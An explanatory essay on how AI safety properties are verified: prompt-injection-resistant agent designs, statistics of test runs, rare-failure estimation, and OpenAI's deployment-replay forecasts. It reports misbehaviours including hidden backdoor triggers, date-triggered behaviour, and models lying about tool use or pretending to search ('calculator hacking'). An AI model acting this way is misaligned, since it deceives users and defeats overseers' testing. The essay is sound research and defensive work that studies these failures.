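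We can separate these reasons by imagining a perfect theory of neural networks that gives every output a network could produce from any set of inputs. With it, researchers could immediately derive the robustness of large image classifiers. They could also settle claims about refusal and honesty much more easily, since they could check whether any email would lead the agent to state a false price. But these claims would still need definitions of danger and deception, which depend partly on other people.

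The theory would help little with the remaining three properties, because it would not show what a novice does with an answer, how often customers ask a particular question, or how rivals and buyers respond to a price.

In these eight examples, the most common reason for running the system is that the property depends on the world. That is the main reason in three cases and part of the reason in two more. A missing shortcut is the whole reason only for large image classifiers. None of the eight relies on a proof that no shortcut exists. The closest is the cryptographic result about planted behaviour, where running the system does not help either. Dependence on the world would be a less common reason in a list with more questions about the inner workings of networks, but people mostly worry about AI systems because of what they might do to others, which does depend on the world.

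The reason a property needs the system to be run affects which runs are useful. If the only obstacle is a missing shortcut, as with image robustness, a run on any suitable computer gives the right answer for the inputs it covers. If the property depends on sellers, a run with simulated sellers replaces a formal model of the market with an informal one, and somebody has to compare the simulated sellers with real ones.

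Even when a safety property can be derived, something usually still has to be measured. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overran their computing budgets. An agent that keeps repeating a failed request can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The remedy is to check the budget before each call to the model, which takes one line of arithmetic. However, the program has to estimate the call's cost beforehand and rely on the provider's report of the actual cost afterwards. Khan could support the estimates only with measurements. The estimates can fail for reasoning models, because providers also charge for hidden text that the limit on a response's length does not cover.

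### Moving a property by redesign

Designers can often change a system so that they no longer need to run it to check a property. Melo and colleagues give the simple example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, but might output a number below 0 or above 1. Its designers could test whether this ever happens, or they could add a final step that turns any number below 0 into 0 and any number above 1 into 1. The output is then certain to be between 0 and 1, though the estimates are no more accurate than before.

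For an agent, the equivalent step is to replace a claim about its intentions with a limit on its permissions. Suppose the firm worries that a seller will hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent forward a confidential supplier list. Only running the system can support the claim that the agent will ignore such instructions, because that claim covers the model's reaction to every possible email. An engineer can instead prove that the program that reads sellers' emails cannot open the supplier list, since this is a claim about permissions.

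*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow this approach. In one, the model must commit to a list of actions before it reads any outside text. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the email's content but not its recipient. Other designs give the outside text to a separate model that has no tools and can pass on only an answer in a strict format, such as a number.

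These designs make an agent less useful. If the purchasing agent saw only a price and a delivery date from each email, sellers could not talk it into anything, but it could not negotiate with them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The design can also determine whether a proof is possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs about leaks caused by hidden instructions, but they do not apply to agents whose model chooses every action as it goes. Such an agent makes no plan before reading untrusted text, so there is no standard to compare its behaviour against.

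Ciliberto and colleagues try to preserve more of the agent's freedom. Their agent chooses its actions one at a time, but has to supply a proof that each action respects a formal contract. A separate program checks the proof and only then carries out the action. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may:

- commit no more than 2,000 euros;
- send a passport only to the consulate;
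- book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

An AI model that both sides chose in advance gives the ratings. The guarantee holds for any agent, even one that would earn a commission from a bad hotel. But it covers only the recorded rating, and whether a hotel rated 7 is any good depends on the rating model. The family still has to rely on a judgement that nobody can prove correct, but that judgement now comes from a smaller component that is easier to test.

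The firm could treat honesty similarly. It could restrict its agent to fixed message templates and have a program fill in every figure from a database of real quotes. An engineer could then prove that the agent never invents a competing quote. But the agent could still mislead a seller by mentioning only the quotes that suit it.

A redesigned property is usually narrower than what people originally wanted. One reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that the essay attacks too broad a claim about DNA synthesis. The proposal it criticizes included machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this is much easier than proving that a machine can make nothing harmful, but the proof gives no protection against other pathogens.

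Users can easily overlook such gaps. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied payments that AI agents make in a digital currency. The user may approve a particular order, merchant and amount, and name a company to submit the payment. The currency's code checks only the details that the user's wallet has signed, which often do not include the order or the company. In a sample of 26,653 payment authorisations, 98.7% took a route that let anyone holding the signature submit the payment. A limit on each payment can also fail to limit the total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents, warns that payments that are each valid can add up to more than the user intended. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also gain new powers without spending anything, for example by opening a free account.

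Some actions may also bypass the limit. Nandi and colleagues constructed pairs of payment histories that differ only by one payment made outside the service. The service's records are identical in both cases, so an auditor with only those records could not tell which history occurred. Engineers have to rule out other routes by examining how the firm has set up its accounts and passwords.

Redesign can help even with planted behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. A buyer who specifies the training method and supplies its random numbers could demand a proof that the developer followed the instructions. This is much harder when the buyer also depends on the developer's expertise, as a firm buying access to a language model does. Even then, the payment program limits how much money a hidden trigger can lose the firm.

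### Whether interpretability could do the same

Interpretability research could in principle supply the missing simpler description. If researchers could reduce an agent's handling of prices to a short set of rules and prove that the network always follows them, they might be able to derive that the agent never misquotes a price. So far, this has worked only on a very small scale, as in the handwritten proofs by Gross and colleagues.

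In most interpretability work, researchers instead run a model on particular text and examine its internal computation as it responds. This can make a run much more informative, for instance by showing that an agent was using the true price internally while it wrote a false one. But the evidence still covers only that run, so supporting the claim about honesty still requires running the system.

Designers could also turn such a reading into an outer limit, using a program that measures an internal signal associated with deception and blocks any email for which it exceeds a threshold. An engineer could then prove that no email leaves with a signal above the threshold. Experiments would still be needed to check whether the signal is high every time the agent deceives someone, much as they are for the quality of the hotel ratings. Even with better interpretability, the fault rate across real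 users and the help given to a novice would still mostly have to be measured by experiment, since neither depends on the model alone.

The evidence on hidden triggers is mixed. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trigger can stay hidden from a defender with full access to the weights, but their result applies to certain simple types of model, and nobody has shown that it covers the usual ways of training language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that one common type of trigger, which an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples, lacks this protection. If the training process can learn the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can repeat the process and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that worked for the attacker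 but stayed hidden from such a defender. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the behaviour, which access to the weights alone does not provide.

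## How many test runs support how strong a claim

A million honest negotiations can show that the purchasing agent rarely lies, but not that it never does. Statisticians work out how rarely with a short calculation called the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent lies in a share *p* of its negotiations, and each negotiation is independent of the rest. The chance of one honest negotiation is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* honest ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would give such a record a chance of less than 5%. The highest value that remains satisfies

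(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 negotiations without a lie, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the agent lies in no more than 0.3% of negotiations. After a million, the bound falls to 3 in a million. To claim that the agent lies less than once in every 1,000 negotiations, the firm needs about 3,000 without a lie. If one lie turns up, the bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of negotiations, and the firm needs about 4,700. Very short records require the exact formula. For example, a model that declines to collude in six games out of six might still collude in up to 39% of games.

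The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 test series of that length would be free of failures. It is not the probability that this agent's rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the agent.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that testing will reveal a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a million test conversations is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%.

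| Test conversations | 95% upper bound if none fails | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

Such a fault would matter in a widely used product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a fault in one of every 10 million would occur about 250 times a day. Developers' tests are much less sensitive than that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) reran real ChatGPT conversations with newer OpenAI models and set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the bound that 100,000 clean runs would give.

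### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

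Combining several less reliable programs achieves a very low failure rate only if they rarely fail together. If three separately written programs each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could establish this independence without the same impossible amount of testing. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. A firm that uses a second language model to check its purchasing agent has a similar problem, since the two models may have been trained on much the same text.

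Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

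Test conversations are much cheaper than test miles. If a simulated negotiation cost 10 cents, 3,000 of them would cost $300. The 3 million needed for a bound of one in a million would cost $300,000, and a bound of one in a billion would cost $300 million.

### What prior belief can add

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, *n* clean runs again give a 95% bound of about 3/*n*, but here the firm can read the 95% as the probability that the agent's failure rate is below the bound.

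Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who begins with no useful knowledge of a system and sees it work for *t* hours should give it only a roughly even chance of working for another *t* hours. At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of surviving *t* hours is *e*^(−λ*t*), and the chance of surviving 2*t* hours is *e*^(−2λ*t*). Integrated over all values of λ with equal weight, these become 1/*t* and 1/(2*t*), so half the systems that survive the first period also survive the second. Similarly, after 1,000 honest negotiations, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be honest is only about 50%.

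A more informative prior can lower this bound. Suppose the agent's previous version completed a million negotiations without a lie, and the firm counts each as a hundredth of a new run. The firm then starts with the equivalent of 10,000 clean runs, and another 1,000 lower the bound to 3 in 11,000. But the new runs provide almost no evidence that a hundredth is the right weight. For example, a prior for GPT-6 Sol based on GPT-6 Astra's honest record in Andon Labs' vending machine tests would have been badly wrong.

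Priors matter most for rare flaws. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that an agent has a certain flaw. If the flaw would appear in one run in 1,000 on average, 3,000 clean runs reduce that probability to about 5%. If it would appear in one run in a million, the same tests reduce the probability only to 49.9%. Confidence that a system has no flaw that rare therefore has to come from something other than these tests, such as a proof about its code.

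### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/*n* bound is valid only if the runs are independent, their inputs come in the same mix as in real use, the judge recognises failures, and the system stays the same.

Testers can easily overcount their independent observations. If they write 20 scenarios and run each 50 times, they have 1,000 runs. But if the scenario determines whether the agent lies, they have only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound on the lying rate is 14% instead of 0.3%.

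The mix of inputs matters because small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get round any safeguards. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B about once in 5,000 attempts, while its worst rewording drew one 45% of the time. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how often the model will fail when customers choose their own words.

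An automatic judge that misses failures weakens the bound. If it detects only half of the agent's lies, a record with no detected lies supports a bound of 6/*n*. False alarms, in contrast, make failures look more common than they are. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. The judge flagged at least one harmful answer for 1.6% of the questions when the model answered each once, and for 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. However, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise an alarm for about 63% of the questions even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

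A new model, a rewritten instruction or an extra tool can change the system's failure rate. The firm then has to start counting test runs again or argue that the change does not matter, which amounts to choosing a prior.

Independence fails most seriously when many copies of an agent share the same fault. Suppose a million firms each use a copy to run one negotiation a day, and the average failure rate is one in 1,000. If the failures come from unlucky token choices, about 1,000 negotiations fail every day, and the number hardly varies. If instead they all come from a shared fault, and an event such as a widely reported bankruptcy triggers it in every copy on one day in 1,000, the average rate is the same, but all million negotiations fail on the same day about once every three years, and none fail on other days.

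Testing is also much less informative about the shared fault. If the developer runs 10,000 negotiations a day for 100 days, it has a million clean runs and an apparent bound of 3 in a million. But it has observed only 100 days, so it can rule out only faults that strike on more than about 3% of days. It had a 90% chance of missing the fault that strikes on one day in 1,000. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Running more copies with today's date would never reveal this.

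### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Plain sampling uses nearly all its test runs on harmless responses. Importance sampling instead draws responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration.

Suppose testers want to know how often a model answers a certain dangerous request. They alter a copy so that it answers in 20% of samples. For each harmful response *x* from the copy, they calculate its probability under the original model, *p*(*x*), and under the copy, *q*(*x*), and count it as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. If this ratio is always 1/2,000, the original fails at a rate of 0.2/2,000, or once in 10,000 attempts. In 500 samples, the copy would produce about 100 harmful responses and the original would probably produce none.

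The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful response that the original can. But if the copy almost never produces a type of harmful response that the original produces fairly often, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which weakened its tendency to refuse. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Some of their estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, but they checked the method against only 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm anything that small. They also tested only single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. The method would be harder to apply to a long negotiation,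 because the ratio *p*/*q* is a product over every token, and small discrepancies accumulate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the copy's weights. The method was tested on more than 300 events with reliable reference values, some with probabilities of one in a billion. For one family of events, defined by whether particular tokens appear, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million, even with training included.

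The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from a retrained copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for these very rare events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. For an estimate of one in 100 million, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. The larger of the two models tested has only about 2.6 billion parameters. The method needs no examples of the failure, but its training process needs a smooth score for how close the model is to failing. Such a score is easier to write for whether a token appears than for whether the model misleads a seller.

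Splitting divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of runs reach a first warning sign, 10% of those reach a second, and so on through nine stages, the last of which is failure, the failure rate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Testers copy the runs that reach each stage and continue from there, so they don't need a billion complete runs.

Liu and colleagues' adaptation for language models pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end badly, and gives the more dangerous groups extra continuations. It weights each response so that the estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, but the grouping affects efficiency. On a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone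 was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because the early part of a story is a poor guide to its ending. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the probability being estimated. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the method did better than the alternatives tested, but those failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of responses, often enough for ordinary testing to detect.

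Splitting is more useful if the definition of failure later changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity after the runs, which raised the true probability of failure almost sevenfold in one test. Reusing their samples gave an error of 1% to 2% for the best groupings. Reusing samples from the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because that method's altered model was geared toward the original kind of failure.

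### When the inputs vary

These methods all start from a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead studied the chance that a random input leads a model to choose a particular next token. They used very small transformers with one to four layers and eight sources of random text. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

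Importance sampling, which here searches for inputs that make the model more likely to produce the chosen token, gave the best results. Another method avoids the search by recording the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and splitting each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records could give about 4.3 billion artificial cases. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

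*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, on the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The paper's own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it sometimes seriously underestimated where its assumed distribution did not match the real activations.

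The best method depends on which kind of error would do more harm. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer an estimate that is usually too high, while someone deciding which of many alarms to investigate might prefer the less biased one. None of these results covers a modern agent. Wu and Hilton point out that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or interaction with the world, whereas a developer could filter out a dangerous token.

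### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Evaluators can also test a modest number of prompts and project how bad the worst will be among many more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Even if no test response shows the behaviour, some prompts will have higher elicitation probabilities than others. The method fits a line to the ten highest and extends it.

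The line is straight only after a transformation of the probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

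Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of one specific sentence as a substitute for harmful answers in general. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

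Angell and colleagues removed one weakness by combining this approach with importance sampling, which let them estimate the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the risk from the rest fairly accurately. But like Jones and colleagues, they drew their test prompts and the prompts they wanted to predict from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

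Extrapolation also assumes that the worst cases continue the pattern of the milder ones, so it would miss a hidden trigger such as a secret ten-token phrase. A deliberate search might find the phrase, but it would not show how often the phrase occurs in use.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate a network's failure rate without running the network on sampled inputs. The estimate would come from a description of the network, as in a proof, but it would be approximate and could be wrong, as in testing.

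If the input to a single ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, we can find by integration that the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 random runs would take far more work, and the estimate would typically be off by about 0.006.

No comparable formula is known for a whole network, so *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulants to compute an approximate description of each layer's activations from that of the layer before. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order ones describe how much each activation varies and how pairs vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

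Wu and colleagues tested this on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of their method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also proved that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, their method's advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU.

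The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling *N* inputs gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1/*N*. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an estimate with a similar computing budget was sometimes within 30% of the truth for a probability 100 times lower than 1/*N*. But the estimation programs often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware.

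The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why knowing a network's structure could help so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant programs applies here too, because the result depends on independence. ARC would have to answer that the weights provide evidence of independence that test records cannot.

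An estimator can be badly wrong if its account of a network leaves out some of the network's structure. Suppose the account implies that the network's average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's kind of estimator would correct its figure only for those 100 inputs, because nothing in its account implies that the others behave the same way. ARC conjectures that a short explanation exists whenever a network behaves this regularly, but the estimator would also need to have that explanation.

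The biggest gap is between random and trained networks. Training can create specific, complicated dependencies among many units, which a method that tracks only low-order cumulants would miss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. For larger networks, it hopes to build an explanation of the structure alongside training, and would accept doubling the total computation. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but the contest also concerns random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

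Even a method that worked on trained language models would need a formal description of the inputs and an exact test for failure. Sellers' emails, unlike bell curves, are hard to describe formally. A firm could use a second language model to generate typical emails and a third to judge the agent's replies, but the estimate would then be only as good as those two models.

The method might still find faults that no amount of sampling could. Wu and Hilton use the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Similarly, an estimator might show that an agent has a hidden trigger without finding the phrase that sets it off. For the models covered by the cryptographic result of Goldwasser and colleagues, no efficient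 method could do this from the weights alone. An explanation built during training might still reveal the trigger if the developer recorded the training honestly.

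## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Even a very precise failure rate from a million test runs describes only the situations in those tests. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. The claim that the model will also be safer in customers' hands needs its own evidence.

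A single success can prove an ability. If the purchasing agent once talks a simulated seller into revealing its costs, it is able to do so. But according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), statistical predictions from test results apply to tasks drawn from the same set. A thousand honest negotiations with simulated sellers therefore support a prediction about the next simulated seller. To extend it to real sellers, someone has to show that the tests have enough fidelity, meaning that they resemble real use in the respects that affect behaviour. Fidelity has three parts:

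- **Inputs** are the messages the system receives, including the history that comes before them and how often each kind occurs.
- **The environment** is everything that responds to the system's actions, such as tools, files and other people, together with the software that runs the model.
- **The model's view of its situation** is what it takes to be happening, including whether it treats the situation as a test.

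The last of these depends on the other two but can fail even when they hold. An agent might receive realistic emails and have working tools, yet treat the negotiation as a test because the seller's address ends in "example.com".

### Replaying real conversations

The simplest way to get realistic inputs is to reuse real ones. OpenAI now does this before it releases a model, using a method it calls deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues measured how well it works:

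1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model, following fixed instructions, counts each known kind. Its share of the answers is the forecast.
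5. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or treatment of the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

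The replay stops after one answer, so nobody has to simulate the user. In preliminary experiments, continuing the conversations for several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Continuing may help more with a purchasing agent. If the previous agent never invented a competing quote, none of the replayed histories would contain an invented one. The replay could then show whether the new agent starts to lie, but not whether it would keep up the lie when the seller asked for details.

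### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two methods that need fewer resources. One uses difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relies on these prompts when it decides whether to launch a model. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

The replay usually predicted correctly whether a rate would rise or fall. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it was right 84% of the time when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The difficult prompts cover only nine of these kinds, which had 13 changes of that size. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts for seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because they drew no extremist content from either the old model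 or the new one. When smaller changes in the nine kinds are included, the replay's lead shrinks, with 20 correct directions out of 27 against the prompts' 16.

The predicted rates were fairly close to the real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

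That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a correlation of about 0.87, almost as high as the replay's for that model.

A formal test gave a similar result. Before they looked at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues predicted that the replay would forecast them better than the assumption of no change. It did so for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage). A few examples, in cases per 100,000 answers, show how uneven the forecasts were:

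| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay predicted that it would become about six times rarer, which would have led anyone relying on the forecast to think the problem was nearly solved. It actually became three times more common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

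Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours the assumption of no change. The replay was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer cannot know before the release which rates will change. The replay can suggest which ones to watch, although for calculator hacking it predicted a large change in the wrong direction.

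The replay did better in the comparison with difficult prompts. Its rates were closer to the real ones for six of nine kinds of harmful content (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the real rates. They had also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before inspecting the real rates. The original forecasts, made before the release, showed no clear advantage over either alternative.

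The replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later audited a replay for that model. This is limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Separating the two sources of error

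A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the replay runs the model under different conditions. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Let *F* be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, *S* the rate when it answers its own, and *R* its real rate. Then

*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

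The ratio *F*/*S* compares two replays under the same conditions, so it measures the effect of the inputs. The ratio *S*/*R* compares a replay with reality on the same inputs, so it measures the effect of the environment. Chance also affects both ratios.

Suppose an agent lies in 30 of every 100,000 messages in use. Replaying its own conversations in a test gives a rate of 10, and replaying its predecessor's gives 12. The test environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3, and using the predecessor's conversations makes it too high by a factor of 1.2. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5. A developer who saw only the combined error could not tell whether to fix the environment or the inputs.

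For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay ran the model on different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected. Such faults are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what users ask.

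But the four models were close relatives with similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a firm gives its purchasing agent the power to sign contracts for the first time, it has no past contract negotiations by that agent to replay.

Misbehaviour rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI's updates, such as changes to the standing instructions it gives the model. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend replaying the most recent conversations available. A firm should also expect a measured rate to become less reliable with time, even if it never replaces the model.

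### Simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts on things outside the conversation. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and servers that have since changed. Rebuilding all of them exactly is often impractical, and letting the candidate model use the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, this simulator writes what the file might contain. They tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. The simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

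- the original conversation, including the real results of the earlier agent's tool calls;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

Realism was measured by showing GPT-5.4 two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

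This is a strong result, but the judge was the same model as the simulator and may have missed the same flaws. A more capable agent might notice details that GPT-5.4 missed. A convincing simulated response can also be wrong, for example if it shows that a file is gone when the real server would have refused to delete it. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own earlier tasks provides better evidence. OpenAI describes the resulting misbehaviour rates as just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

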